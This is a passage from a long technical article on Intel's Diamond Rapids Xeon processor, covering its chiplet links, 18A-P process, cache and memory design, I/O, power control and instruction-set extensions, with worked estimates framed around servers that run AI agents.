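Intel's earlier large Xeons joined their chiplets with EMIB, the Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge. Each bridge is a sliver of silicon buried in the substrate under the edges of two neighbouring chips. A factory can print much finer wires on silicon than on a resin board, so a bridge fits more connections along each millimetre of a chip's edge. StorageReview's *Intel Hot Chips 2026* (2026) mentions EMIB and 12 compute tiles made on 18A in Intel's recap of Clearwater Forest. Rißka called the absence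 of EMIB from Diamond Rapids surprising.

Without bridges, Intel has fewer parts to make and align, and the chips no longer have to sit edge to edge. *Intel's UCIe-S Hits 48 Gb/s on 22nm, Beats 3nm EMIB*, from gentic.news, describes an Intel test link that sent 48 gigabits per second per wire across up to 30 millimetres of ordinary substrate. The link had three times the data rate of an EMIB design made on a newer process and carried 2.8 times as much data in the same space.

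These results don't apply directly to Diamond Rapids because its links run at a third of the test link's speed, which is also the speed the comparison implies for the EMIB design. If density falls in proportion to speed, the Diamond Rapids links would carry about 7% less data in the same space than that EMIB design (2.8 / 3 ≈ 0.93). By this estimate, Intel gives up a little bandwidth by leaving out the bridges.

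The new links probably use more energy and add more delay than the bridges did. Longer wires take more energy per bit, and the circuits at both ends need time to send and recover the signal. A commenter on ServeTheHome's report argued that the bridges were complex and costly but let several chips behave like one large chip, and that the new links are a step backward in this respect. Intel has published no figures for the energy or delay of the links in Diamond Rapids, so the size of either increase is hard to judge.

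Intel still offers EMIB as a product. Orders were growing in July for EMIB-T, a newer version with vertical connections through the bridge, according to Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026). Customers want it for AI processors much larger than a Xeon. The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks the main limits at that size are forming the solder bumps, placing the parts accurately and getting enough working packages. Intel exhibited a 240 by 240 millimetre test package that was badly warped. Using plain copper links in Diamond Rapids might leave more EMIB capacity for these customers, though Intel has not given that as a reason.

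### What changed since Granite Rapids

Granite Rapids, the current Xeon 6 with P-cores, has up to three large compute chiplets and two smaller ones for external connections. Each compute chiplet has its own memory controllers, so a core can reach the memory attached to its own chiplet directly. To reach memory attached to another compute chiplet, it has to go through one or two EMIB bridges. Programs therefore run fastest if the operating system keeps their data close to the cores that use it.

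Clearwater Forest kept the memory controllers in the base tiles under the cores. In Diamond Rapids, Intel moved them to the fabric hubs, an arrangement that Rißka and ServeTheHome both compare to AMD's server processors. Every memory request that misses the caches now has to travel through the substrate to a hub, so a large cache matters more because it reduces the number of these trips.

In return, the number of memory channels no longer depends on the number of compute chiplets. A Granite Rapids processor with fewer compute chiplets also has fewer memory channels, but a Diamond Rapids with two compute blocks could keep all 16. Intel can also move the cores to a newer process without redesigning the memory controllers, which contain a lot of analog circuitry that is slow to adapt.

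It is less clear whether all memory is equally far from a given core. Leong writes that the copper links connect each base tile to both hubs. The ServeTheHome commenter instead read Intel's diagrams as showing both links from a block going to the nearest hub. In that case, a request for data in memory attached to the far hub would have to pass through the near hub first, so programs would still benefit from placing their data carefully.

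### How 18A works

18A introduced two changes to Intel's manufacturing, which Intel (2024) calls RibbonFET and PowerVia. RibbonFET is Intel's version of the gate-all-around transistor. A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on a gate allows or stops a current through a channel. In the previous type, the FinFET, the channel is an upright fin and the gate covers three of its sides. In RibbonFET, the channel is a stack of thin horizontal ribbons and the gate surrounds each of them. This gives the gate better control, so less current leaks when the switch is off, and the transistor can work at a lower voltage.

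PowerVia moves the power wires to the back of the chip. In most chips, power and signal wires share the layers on top of the transistors. Some voltage is lost as power passes through all of those layers, and the power wires take up room that signal wires could use. With 18A, Intel builds the transistors and signal wires first, then turns the wafer over, grinds away most of the silicon and adds the power wires.

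In June, Intel (2026) reported figures for the second change at the VLSI Symposium, a conference on chip technology. Circuits needed 11 percent less area than on a similar process that supplies power from the front, and sudden drops in voltage were ten times smaller. A designer can use this for up to 6 percent higher clock speed or over 15 percent less dynamic power, which is the power that transistors use when they switch. In a separate talk, Intel reported that CPU cores built with both changes reached about 30 percent higher clock speeds in tests at a low voltage of around 0.5 volts. A processor with 256 cores is likely to benefit from this, because its power limit rarely allows all cores to run at high voltage at once.

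### What 18A-P adds

Intel's main claim for 18A-P is that it offers either 9 percent higher performance than 18A at the same power or 18 percent lower power at the same performance. Other improvements include 10 to 30 percent lower resistance in the vertical connections between wiring layers and a new type of two-contact transistor that carries more current. Sistla's slides also list "33% tighter skew corners", meaning the fastest and slowest transistors the factory produces differ less, so designers can leave a smaller safety margin for the slow ones.

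According to a footnote on Sistla's slide, the 9 and 18 percent figures are based on "an industry standard core sub block", so Intel measured part of a commonly used core design, not a Panther Cove core or a complete Diamond Rapids. This is a reasonable way to compare two processes, since using a familiar circuit keeps other design changes from affecting the result. But the figures don't predict a product's speed or power, which also depend on the cores, the caches, the memory and the links between the chiplets.

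As a hypothetical example, consider a processor that draws 500 watts, including 20 watts for each of its 16 core chiplets, or 320 watts in total for the chiplets. If 18A-P cuts the core chiplets' power by 18 percent, the processor draws about 58 watts less, a saving of about 12 percent. The power of the base tiles and hubs stays the same, because Intel makes them on other processes.

The 9 percent is also relative to 18A, whereas Granite Rapids uses Intel 3, so it isn't the improvement a customer would see when replacing a Granite Rapids server. That improvement could well be larger, since it also includes the step from Intel 3 to 18A and the new core.

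### Heat in a stacked chip

Intel also reports 20 to 40 percent better thermal resistance for 18A-P. Thermal resistance measures how many degrees hotter a part becomes for each watt that has to flow out of it:

temperature rise = power × thermal resistance

Lower is better, and this improvement may matter as much to Diamond Rapids as the other two figures. In an ordinary chip, a thick layer of silicon between the transistors and the cooler carries heat upward and spreads it sideways from busy spots. To supply power from the back, a manufacturer grinds most of that silicon away. The transistors end up between two stacks of wiring, and their heat has to escape through metal and insulation, which mostly conduct it less well than silicon does.

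Stacking adds to the problem. The core chiplets are on top, closest to the cooler, which makes sense because they produce most of the heat. But heat from the base tile below has to pass through the hot cores to reach the cooler. Hot transistors also leak more current, which produces more heat. If a core gets too hot, the processor has to lower its clock speed.

If one of the 20-watt core chiplets from the last example has a thermal resistance of 1 °C per watt, and the lid and cooler above it add another 1 °C per watt, the transistors run 20 × 2 = 40 °C hotter than the surrounding air. If 18A-P lowers the chiplet's resistance by 20 to 40 percent, the rise falls to between 32 and 36 °C. That is only a 10 to 20 percent reduction, because the process doesn't change the resistance of the lid and cooler.

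### Production and customers in late 2026

18A is in mass production. In July, Intel reported that output had grown by more than 50 percent in one quarter and was about 25 percent above target. It had also cut the cost of its main Panther Lake model, a laptop processor made on 18A, by roughly half since the start of the year.

Yields have risen too, although Intel has released few numbers. Lapedus, in *Analyst*, put them at roughly 55 percent in July 2025 and quoted a financial analyst's estimate of over 60 percent around the launch of Panther Lake. The same analyst estimated the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's yield at 70 to 80 percent when it introduced its competing 2 nm process. On 18 November 2026, Intel's chief executive, Tan, said that 18A yield was "now at 70%", but he did not specify which measure of yield he meant (Rojas, 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip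 process*).

Under the yield formula, a 70 percent yield implies 0.36 defects per square centimetre for a 1 cm² chip, 0.71 for a 0.5 cm² chip and 0.18 for a 2 cm² chip. At 0.36, which is close to the 0.4 in the earlier example, a 0.5 cm² chiplet would yield 84 percent. Tan's figure is also for 18A, while Diamond Rapids needs 18A-P. The two processes follow the same design rules and probably share many sources of defects, but Intel hasn't published a yield for 18A-P.

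18A-P entered risk production in June. At this stage, a manufacturer makes small batches to prove that a process works before mass production (Stan, 2026, *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*). Intel said in October that it planned to use 18A-P in its own products by the end of the year (박, 2026, *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?*). 권 (2026), in *인텔 "1.8나노급 18A-P 공정, 외부 고객사 확보"*, expects full operation in 2027. Both dates fit a processor that goes on sale in 2027, since a server chip spends months in production, assembly and testing.

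Outside customers of Intel Foundry, Intel's manufacturing division, matter to Diamond Rapids indirectly. They help pay for the factories, and their orders show whether other chip designers trust the process, but they also compete with Xeon for capacity. Intel Foundry still works almost entirely for Intel. In the second quarter, outside customers provided only $293 million, or about 5 percent, of its $5.8 billion in revenue. Its revenue rose to $6.7 billion in the third quarter, but Blackwood (2026) notes in *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results* that this again includes sales to other parts of Intel.

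Tan announced a first outside customer for 18A in the same November appearance, and Intel's technology chief later said the contract was for 18A-P. Intel did not disclose the customer's name, the volume or the expected revenue. Stan pointed out that Intel did not explain how the new deal differed from that of Socionext, a Japanese chip designer that had already said in August it would use 18A-P.

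Apple may become a larger customer. Tom's Hardware's *Intel moves closer to building Apple's entry-level M-series chips on 18A* covers an analyst's November 2025 report that Apple was evaluating 18A-P and that Intel could ship chips to Apple in mid-2027. Neither company has confirmed a deal. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Foundry secures contract to build Microsoft's Maia 2 next-gen AI processor* covers a similar report about a Microsoft AI chip on 18A or 18A-P. According to the article, if that chip has one compute die near the maximum size, 18A's defect density must be on course to become quite low.

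Microsoft's confirmed agreement, also from 18 November, instead covers the use of EMIB in chips that Microsoft designs for its Azure cloud service and a supply of Xeons for several years, including Diamond Rapids. *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026) describes Microsoft as the first company to commit publicly to the packaging technology. Oracle also plans systems with Diamond Rapids. In early December, *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals* (Shilov, 2026) reported that some foundry customers were considering buying shares in Intel or paying in advance to secure capacity. This suggests strong demand, but it does not commit those customers to placing orders.

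Diamond Rapids also depends on Intel's older processes. Intel Foundry will make and package the entire processor, according to TrendForce's *Intel Unveils Three AI Architectures at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), and six of the 22 pieces are made on Intel 3 or its 3-T version. If the Intel 3 problems behind the 2026 Xeon shortage continue into 2027, good 18A-P chiplets could have to wait for base tiles and hubs.

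## Diamond Rapids: cache, memory and connections

Diamond Rapids has a larger last-level cache but a longer path to main memory. The larger cache may make up for the longer path, depending on the program and on latencies that Intel did not disclose in August.

### One request from core to memory

Suppose a core is running the refund tests and needs the tax rate for an order. Processors move data in blocks of 64 bytes, called cache lines, so the core requests the whole line that contains the tax rate. It checks its own caches first, the largest of which is the L2. Sistla's slides don't give the L2's size. HotHardware's *Intel Diamond Rapids Xeon 7 CPU Leaks With Massive 240MB L3 Cache* reports a leak of a 32-core sample with 64 megabytes of L2, or 2 megabytes per core, the same as in Granite Rapids. The sample ran at only 1.1 GHz in Intel's labs, so the final product may differ.

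If the line isn't in the L2, the request goes down to the base tile through what Intel calls a 3D crossbar. A crossbar is a switch that can connect any input directly to any output. Granite Rapids instead has a mesh, a grid of wires on which a request moves from stop to stop. According to Chips and Cheese's *A Look into Intel Xeon 6’s Memory Subsystem*, each core shares its stop with a slice of the last-level cache. A request may therefore have to cross much of the processor to reach the right slice. A crossbar can shorten the path, but a complete one for 64 cores needs a huge number of wires, and the slides don't show how Intel arranged them.

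The base tile then searches its 320 megabytes of last-level cache. Its circuits also track which lines the 64 cores above have in their L2 caches, so the tile can get the line from another core if necessary.

If the block does not hold the requested line, the request crosses the package to a fabric hub. A circuit called the home agent checks whether another block has a newer copy of the line. If none does, a memory controller reads the line from a memory module. If the operator uses memory encryption, an engine in the hub decrypts the line. The line then travels back to the core.

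Sistla's slides give no latency, the time from a request to the arrival of the data, for any of these steps. That includes the L2, the last-level cache, main memory and data that comes from another block. Invented numbers can still show what is at stake:

average wait after an L2 miss = cache latency + miss rate × extra time for memory

Suppose checking the last-level cache takes 30 nanoseconds. In an older design with a smaller cache, half of the requests miss it, and memory takes another 100 nanoseconds. The average wait is 30 + 0.5 × 100 = 80 nanoseconds. In a newer design, a larger cache cuts the misses to 30 percent, but going through a hub raises the extra time to 130 nanoseconds. The average wait falls to 69 nanoseconds. But for a program with so much data that 90 percent of requests miss the cache in both designs, the average wait rises from 120 to 147 nanoseconds.

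In June, Kechichian (2026), in *Data Center Business Strategy*, promised "Uniform Memory Latency" for Diamond Rapids but gave no figure. If all memory is equally far from every core, Leong's account of links from each base tile to both hubs is probably right. But uniform latency isn't necessarily low, since Diamond Rapids cores, unlike Granite Rapids cores, have no memory attached to their own chiplet. For the SC26 supercomputing conference in November, Intel (2026) advertised a memory system "designed to keep cores fed", also without giving figures.

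### Four caches of 320 megabytes

The largest Diamond Rapids has 1.28 gigabytes of last-level cache, split into four separate caches of 320 megabytes, one for each block of 64 cores. Each block has as many cores and as much last-level cache as an entire Emerald Rapids, a Xeon from 2023, for which SemiAnalysis gave 5 megabytes per core and 320 in total.

The division matters when a program runs on all 256 cores and they all use the same data. Suppose the cores look up random entries in a 300-megabyte index. Each block soon has its own copy, so nearly all lookups are fast, but the four copies take up 1.2 gigabytes of cache.

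Each block's cache can hold at most 320 megabytes of a 1-gigabyte index, so about two thirds of the lookups have to leave the block, even though the four caches together have room for the whole index. A programmer can avoid this by splitting the index into four 250-megabyte parts and having each block search only one. Every query then has to go to all four blocks, and the program has to combine their results.

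A program that uses only one core also has less cache available than the headline figure suggests. It can fill up to 320 megabytes in Diamond Rapids. Granite Rapids runs a single mesh across its compute chiplets, so one core can spread its data over the whole cache, which is larger than 320 megabytes in the top models. (Operators can also divide that processor into zones, which keeps data closer to the cores.)

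The four caches suit agents that run side by side, because the agents' tools mostly work on separate data. If one agent's test run fills its block's cache, it slows down only the other cores in that block. If 64 sandboxes in one block run the same Python interpreter from the same files, the last-level cache may need only one copy of the interpreter's code. Kechichian lists Clearwater Forest's large cache as an advantage for tool sandboxes. That chip has 576 megabytes for 288 cores, or 2 megabytes per core, compared with 5 megabytes per core in Diamond Rapids.

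### Twice the bandwidth for twice the cores

All the cores also share the memory bandwidth of 1.64 terabytes per second. This bandwidth requires MRDIMMs, which reach 12,800 MT/s by reading two ranks at half that speed each and merging the two streams in a buffer on the module. Real programs get somewhat less than the maximum bandwidth because memory chips must regularly refresh their contents and lose time switching between reading and writing.

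For comparison, Intel's *Performance Index*, a collection of test configurations, includes a server with two 128-core Xeon 6980P processors, the top Granite Rapids model. The server has 24 MRDIMMs at 8,800 MT/s, so each processor has 12 channels and a maximum bandwidth of 12 × 8 bytes × 8,800 MT/s, or about 845 gigabytes per second. The table compares the 6980P with Diamond Rapids.

| | Granite Rapids (Xeon 6980P) | Diamond Rapids (largest version) | Change |
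|---|---|---|---|
| Cores | 128 | 256 | 2 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 845 GB/s | 1,638 GB/s | 1.94 times |
| Memory bandwidth per core | 6.6 GB/s | 6.4 GB/s | −3% |
| Last-level cache | 504 MB | 1,280 MB | 2.5 times |
| Last-level cache per core | 3.9 MB | 5 MB | +27% |
| PCIe bandwidth, each way | 384 GB/s | 1,024 GB/s | 2.7 times |
| PCIe bandwidth per core | 3 GB/s | 4 GB/s | +33% |

The cache figure for Granite Rapids is consistent with 4 megabytes per slice, the amount in a related model that Chips and Cheese describes as having 480 megabytes in 120 slices. HotHardware's maximum of 288 megabytes for Granite Rapids is too low.

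Total memory bandwidth nearly doubles, but bandwidth per core stays about the same. In June, Kechichian announced twice the memory bandwidth and 50 percent more cores. With 192 cores, each would have 8.5 gigabytes per second, 29 percent more than in Granite Rapids. By August the maximum was 256 cores, and ServeTheHome suspects that Intel added this version to match AMD. Intel evidently did not add memory channels to go with the extra cores. A customer who needs more bandwidth per core could buy a smaller model. If a 128-core version keeps all 16 channels, each core gets 12.8 gigabytes per second.

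With ordinary DDR5 modules, a Diamond Rapids core gets 17 percent less memory bandwidth than a Granite Rapids core. Granite Rapids takes DDR5 at up to 6,400 MT/s, which gives each of its 128 cores 4.8 gigabytes per second. Diamond Rapids takes DDR5-8000, which gives each of its 256 cores 4.0 gigabytes per second. An operator who fills all 256 cores with work that needs a lot of memory bandwidth will therefore probably want MRDIMMs, whatever their price.

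How much this matters to agents depends on their tools. A program that compares a question with every entry in a 100-gigabyte index has to read the whole index from memory. Diamond Rapids' higher total bandwidth cuts the minimum time for this from 0.12 seconds on Granite Rapids to 0.06. Retrieval also had the largest CPU share of the tasks measured by Raj and colleagues and by Choi and colleagues. Compilers and test suites usually reuse more of their data, so they depend more on the caches and the speed of the cores. They also run in bursts, and a busy core can use bandwidth that idle cores leave free.

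### How the cores keep their copies consistent

When several cores have copies of the same data, the processor has to prevent them from using old values. Suppose an agent's harness keeps a count of free sandboxes in memory, and the count is 1. Core A and core B both read it, so each has a copy of the cache line in its L2. Core A assigns the sandbox to an agent and has to write 0. If core B kept its old copy, it could assign the same sandbox to a second agent.

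Core A therefore has to be the only core holding the line before it writes. The processor sends core B a message called a snoop, and core B discards its copy. The next time core B needs the count, the line is no longer in its cache, so the processor gets the new value from core A. Engineers call this guarantee cache coherence.

Contacting all 255 other cores every time would soon crowd out useful traffic. Designers therefore add a snoop filter, a table on the chip that records which caches may hold which lines, so the processor can contact only the relevant cores. Granite Rapids has a piece of this table at each stop of its mesh. Earlier Xeons also kept a directory in main memory, where a few bits next to each line recorded whether a distant cache, such as one in the server's other processor, might have a copy.

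These bits took up space meant for error correction. A typical server module stores 16 bytes of check data with every 64 bytes of ordinary data, and the memory controller uses the check data to find and repair errors. If some of the check bits hold directory entries, fewer are left for repairs. This matters most when a whole memory chip fails and the controller has to reconstruct its contents from the other chips.

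The directory also caused extra traffic. The home agent had to read from memory before it could determine whether to contact a distant cache. When another processor took a copy of a line, the home agent sometimes had to write the line back to memory just to change its directory bits.

In Diamond Rapids, Intel replaces the directory with a snoop filter in the fabric hubs. The home agent can check the filter without waiting for memory, and a change of status no longer requires a memory write. All the check bits are available for error correction again. Sistla's slides list lower latency and less coherence traffic as expected benefits but include no figures for either.

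An on-chip filter has less room than main memory. The last-level caches alone hold 1.28 billion bytes, or 20 million lines of 64 bytes each. If the filter used a 4-byte entry for each line, it would take up 80 megabytes. A designer can make the filter smaller, but when it is full, the hub has to remove an entry and make the caches discard that line, even if a core is still using it. Intel has not given the filter's size or an estimate of how often this happens.

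AI agents in separate sandboxes seldom write to the same cache lines, so they cause few snoops between cores. They still benefit from the new filter, because the home agent has to check for other copies on every request that reaches it. The gain could be larger for a database or job queue that all the agents share. The time to pass a line between blocks is unknown, so software whose threads exchange a lot of data is safest within the 64 cores of one block.

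### Eight ports with three possible uses

The two fabric hubs each have four 16-lane ports, for a total of 128 lanes. A PCIe Gen6 lane carries 64 gigabits, or 8 gigabytes, per second in each direction, so one port carries 128 gigabytes per second each way and all eight carry 1,024. The "2TB/s" on Sistla's slides is the sum of both directions. PCIe Gen6 sends data in units of 256 bytes, of which 20 go to link management and error checks. That leaves at most 944 gigabytes per second each way.

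Each port can carry PCIe, CXL or UPI (Ultra Path Interconnect), Intel's connection between the processors in one server. On the platform that Granite Rapids shares with Clearwater Forest, a processor has up to six UPI links in addition to its 96 PCIe Gen5 lanes. In Diamond Rapids, the UPI links use some of the processor's 128 lanes. If a two-processor server uses three of the eight ports on each processor to join them, each processor has 5 × 16 = 80 lanes left for devices. That is fewer than the 96 on Granite Rapids, but their total speed is higher, at 640 gigabytes per second against 384. Each hub also has four slower Gen4 lanes for basic server equipment.

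For agents, fast ports are especially useful for moving KV caches. In the earlier bug-fix example, a long conversation had a cache of 16.4 gigabytes. A GPU with a 16-lane Gen6 connection could send it to the CPU's memory in about 0.13 seconds and retrieve it as quickly after a long test run. If the operator deleted the cache instead, the GPU would need 14 seconds to reprocess all 100,000 tokens at the speed assumed in that example. With one 128-gigabyte module in each of its 16 channels, a Diamond Rapids server could hold about 125 such caches, minus the space its own programs need. Chang and colleagues found that agents often sit idle for minutes or hours, so moving their caches to the CPU's memory could free a lot of expensive GPU memory.

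Each hub also has up to 16 megabytes of I/O cache. This kind of cache can hold small pieces of data moving to or from a device, such as a network message with a tool's result, and avoid an access to main memory.

### Adding memory through CXL

The CXL standard has three parts, according to AnandTech. CXL.io handles ordinary device traffic, CXL.cache lets a device keep coherent copies of the processor's data, and CXL.memory lets the processor use memory on the device as its own. An operator who has filled all the memory slots can therefore add more memory on a CXL card.

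One 16-lane CXL port carries up to 128 gigabytes per second in each direction, slightly more than the 102 gigabytes per second of a single memory channel at 12,800 MT/s. But the data must pass through the port and a second memory controller on the card, so each access takes longer, often about twice as long as with ordinary memory. Intel has not given a CXL access time for Diamond Rapids.

The slides list two ways to use this memory. In the one-level mode (1LM), the operating system treats the CXL memory as a separate, slower area and manages what is stored there, which gives programmers more control. In the flat two-level mode (Flat2LM), the memory appears to programs as a single large area, and the hardware moves recently used data into the faster part, so this mode works with software that wasn't written for CXL. The hubs also support mirroring, which keeps two copies of the data so that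 the server can keep running if a module fails, but halves the usable capacity.

CXL memory could suit paused sandboxes. If 1,000 paused sandboxes each hold 2 gigabytes, they need 2 terabytes of memory but hardly any bandwidth until their agents resume. The operator could leave them in CXL memory and keep the fast channels for running sandboxes. CXL would help much less with searches through a large index, which need high bandwidth all the time.

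### Separate control of power

A processor can save power by lowering its clock speed and voltage together. The power its transistors use for switching is roughly

power = capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

where the capacitance depends on the circuits and how much of the chip is active. If both the voltage and the clock speed fall by 20 percent, switching power drops to 0.8³, or 51 percent.

Diamond Rapids makes this adjustment separately for four areas: the cores, the cache and wiring of the compute building blocks, the external connections, and the memory system. If the external connections use 50 watts for switching and an operator's job hardly needs them, the same reduction saves about 24 watts, which the cores can use to run faster. A retrieval server could slow down its cores while keeping the memory system at full speed. The benefit is smaller on a server that runs many kinds of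 agents at once, because some of them will usually be using each area.

PCIe connections can switch off some of their lanes when there is little traffic, without interrupting the link. Priority Core Turbo lets selected cores run faster than the rest. In an October product deck for the current Xeon 6, Intel (2026) recommends it for CPUs that manage GPUs, where a few threads often hold up the whole server.

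Diamond Rapids also has a new idle state in which a core sleeps but keeps the contents of its L2 cache. Processors usually empty this cache in deeper idle states to save more power. Refilling 2 megabytes of L2 at 6.4 gigabytes per second would take at least 0.3 milliseconds. This delay is negligible for a test run of several minutes, but not for an agent that repeatedly wakes a core for file operations that take a millisecond each.

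## Diamond Rapids: cores, instructions and built-in accelerators

Intel has said far more about how the 256 cores of Diamond Rapids get their data than about the cores themselves. Their name, Panther Cove, appears in the Linux source code. The patch *x86/cpu* edits the list that Linux uses to recognize processors. This list pairs Granite Rapids with a core called Redwood Cove and Diamond Rapids with Panther Cove. Mi (2026), an Intel engineer, used the same name in *perf/x86/intel* when he added support for the core's performance counters. These circuits count events such as cache misses. Once outside testers have the hardware, they can use the counters to find out what slows a program down. Wccftech's *Intel Diamond Rapids Xeon 7 CPUs Built on 18A-P* calls the core "Panther Cove-X". Linux also puts an X after the names of large server chips.

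### What Intel has left out

Intel did not explain the core's design at Hot Chips, as Tom's Hardware noted. It did not say how many instructions the core can start per clock cycle, how many calculation units it has or what its clock speed is. A core's speed is the instructions it completes per cycle multiplied by its cycles per second, so neither number is much use without the other. If Panther Cove completed 15 percent more instructions per cycle than Redwood Cove but ran at a 10 percent lower clock speed, because twice as many cores share the power supply, each core would be only 3.5 percent faster (1.15 × 0.9 = 1.035).

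In material for the SC26 conference in November, Intel confirmed the APX, AMX and AVX 10.2 instruction sets and repeated the August figures for cores, cache and memory, according to ServerNews' *Кремниевая фотоника и Xeon нового поколения* (2026). Intel's conference page also advertises "dedicated execution resources" and FP64 capability, but gives no FP64 speed.

If Panther Cove can do 32 FP64 calculations per cycle, as the P-cores in current Xeons can, then 256 cores running at 2.5 GHz would do about 20 trillion per second. The memory delivers at most 1.64 terabytes per second, or 205 billion FP64 numbers. To keep the cores busy, a simulation would therefore have to do about 100 calculations with each number it fetches from memory. Many simulations do far fewer, so their speed depends more on the caches and memory than on the peak speed of the cores.

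### APX: twice as many registers

A core calculates with values held in registers, which are tiny storage locations it can read almost instantly. Intel and AMD processors share an instruction set called x86, whose 64-bit version gives programs 16 general-purpose registers for whole numbers and memory addresses. APX (Advanced Performance Extensions) raises this to 32. The 64-bit Arm instruction set already has 31.

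Suppose a loop uses 20 values in every pass, such as counters, addresses and running totals. One of the 16 registers normally holds the address of the program's stack, a working area in memory, so the loop has 15 left. The compiler, which translates source code into instructions, has to put the other five values in memory, a step called spilling.

If every pass changes all 20 values, the core has to load and store each of the five spilled ones, which adds ten instructions. A pass that would otherwise take 40 instructions takes 50. At four instructions per cycle and 2.5 GHz, a billion passes take 5 seconds instead of 4. With APX, all 20 values fit in registers, so the core doesn't need the extra instructions.

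The actual saving is often smaller. Spilled values usually stay in the core's fastest cache, a single x86 instruction can combine a load with a calculation, and the core can often load one value while it calculates with another. A loop with only 12 values gains nothing from the extra registers.

APX also adds three-operand instructions. Most x86 instructions for whole numbers overwrite one of their inputs, so to add *a* and *b* and keep *a*, a program first has to copy *a* to another register. A three-operand instruction writes the sum to a third register, so the program doesn't need the copy. Sistla's slides also list instructions that speed up spilling and new conditional instructions that let a program avoid some jumps. Jumps slow a program down when the core wrongly predicts where the program will go next.

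When Intel announced APX in 2023, it estimated from simulations of a standard benchmark that recompiled programs would need 10 percent fewer loads and over 20 percent fewer stores. These are counts of memory operations, so they don't show how much faster the programs would run. In the slides, Sistla promises a "performance increase on recompiled SW" but gives no measured speed.

Even a good result would barely shorten an agent's total running time. If APX made all tools 5 percent faster, the 9-second step from the earlier example, which includes 3 seconds of tool time, would take 8.86 seconds. An operator with many busy cores would benefit more, since 5 percent of 256 cores is about 13 cores.

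Old programs still run on Diamond Rapids, but they don't use the new registers until someone recompiles them. The source code can stay the same. GCC, a widely used compiler, has had a Diamond Rapids setting since version 15, according to Intel (2025). But a program that relies on APX does not run on processors without it, so a cloud company with servers of different ages needs two versions of each program or has to do without APX. This could be easier for Java and JavaScript programs because their runtimes produce machine code on the server while the program runs. Once the runtimes support APX, these programs can use the new registers without any work by their developers.

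### AMX: multiplying blocks of numbers

Most of the work in running a neural network is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers, and each number in the product of two matrices is a sum of many products. AMX (Advanced Matrix Extensions), which Intel introduced in its 2023 Xeons, gives each core a circuit for multiplying matrices and eight "tile" registers, which store numbers and are unrelated to the silicon tiles in the package. Each register holds up to 16 rows of 64 bytes, or 1 kilobyte.

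With 8-bit numbers, a program loads the data for 16 tokens into one tile, with one row of 64 numbers per token. It loads a block of the model's weights into a second tile, arranged as 16 columns of 64 numbers. A single instruction then combines every row of the first with every column of the second. This gives 16 × 16 = 256 results, each the sum of 64 products, and takes 16,384 multiplications and as many additions. The core adds the results to running totals in a third tile, which uses 32-bit numbers so that the sums don't overflow.

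A network layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs needs 1,024 such instructions to process 16 tokens. With only one token, only one row of the first tile is filled, and a sixteenth of the circuit's capacity does useful work. AMX is therefore much better suited to reading a prompt, which has many tokens, than to writing an answer for one user.

AVX 10.2 is the newest version of Intel's vector instructions. A vector instruction applies the same operation to a row of numbers at once, using 64-byte registers. This makes it less powerful than AMX for matrices but much more flexible. Programs use vector instructions to compare text, process images, do scientific calculations and run the parts of a neural network that aren't matrix multiplications. The table gives the number of multiply-adds (one multiplication plus one addition) per instruction.

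| Number format | AMX | AVX | AMX support |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 (8-bit whole numbers) | 16,384 | 64 | Current Xeons |
| FP8 | 16,384 | Conversion only | New in Diamond Rapids |
| BF16 and FP16 | 8,192 | 32 | Current Xeons |
| TF32 (a shortened 32-bit format) | 4,096 | 16, as full 32-bit numbers | New in Diamond Rapids |
| FP64 | None | 8 | None |

The AMX instruction takes longer, so the difference in speed is smaller than the table suggests. A current Xeon core can start one AMX instruction every 16 cycles and two of the vector instructions every cycle. With 8-bit numbers, that is 1,024 multiply-adds per cycle with AMX and 128 with AVX, a factor of eight.

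The formats for current chips come from a February presentation by Intel (2026) on workstation processors, and the two new ones come from Intel's list for GCC. Developers of many recent language models publish their weights in FP8. A current Xeon has to convert these weights to a 16-bit format, which doubles their size in memory, or round them again to INT8.

INT8 has the same size as FP8 but spaces its values evenly. If a group of weights ranges from −448 to 448, the limits of a common FP8 format, INT8 values are about 3.5 apart, so a weight of 1 rounds to 0. FP8 has closely spaced values near zero and can represent 1 exactly, but it is coarser than INT8 for the largest weights. Developers reduce INT8's rounding error by scaling small groups of weights separately, which takes extra work and testing.

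Intel's GCC list also includes instructions that move rows directly from the AMX tiles to the vector registers. A neural network usually applies a simple function to every result of a matrix multiplication. Until now, a program had to write the tile to memory and read it back with vector instructions before applying that function.

AVX 10.2 changes less for servers, because Xeons have had 64-byte vectors since 2017 under the name AVX-512. One reader of Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 7 'Diamond Rapids' CPUs officially launching in 2027* (2026) called it "insignificant" for servers for this reason, and another described most of the additions apart from FP8 as minor. That seems right for most agent tools. Software developers can check what a processor supports more easily, though, because one AVX10 version number replaces a long list of separate features.

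Phoronix's *Intel Preps GCC Compiler For New AMX & ISA Features* praised Intel for submitting compiler support well before the release of Diamond Rapids. Programmers can therefore prepare their software before they have the processor to test it on.

### AI models that suit a CPU

Agents use many small models besides the main language model. An embedding model turns a passage of text into a list of numbers so a search program can find passages with a similar meaning. A reranker reads the question together with each passage the search found and scores how well they match. Other small models sort requests by topic or check web pages for hidden instructions that could mislead the agent.

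These models suit AMX because they process all their input in parallel and return a short result. Suppose an agent reranks 50 passages of 500 tokens each, using a model with 300 million parameters. This takes 1.5 × 10¹³ calculations, at two per parameter for each token. If Panther Cove keeps the AMX speed of current cores, 256 of them at 2 GHz could do about 10¹⁵ calculations per second with 8-bit numbers. Software rarely gets close to that maximum, but at a tenth of it, the reranking would still take only about 0.15 seconds.

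At the same speed, the same processor would need 28 seconds to read the bug-fix example's 20,000-token prompt with a 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 2.8 seconds for the invented GPU. The processor would also write long answers slowly with such a model, because memory bandwidth limits decode.

When a small model runs on the CPU, where the search program and its data already are, the passages don't have to be sent to a GPU. The operator also doesn't have to reserve expensive GPU memory for a model that agents use only occasionally. But a core that is running a reranker can't run tests at the same time. If agents use the small model constantly, a GPU that processes requests from many of them together will probably cost less.

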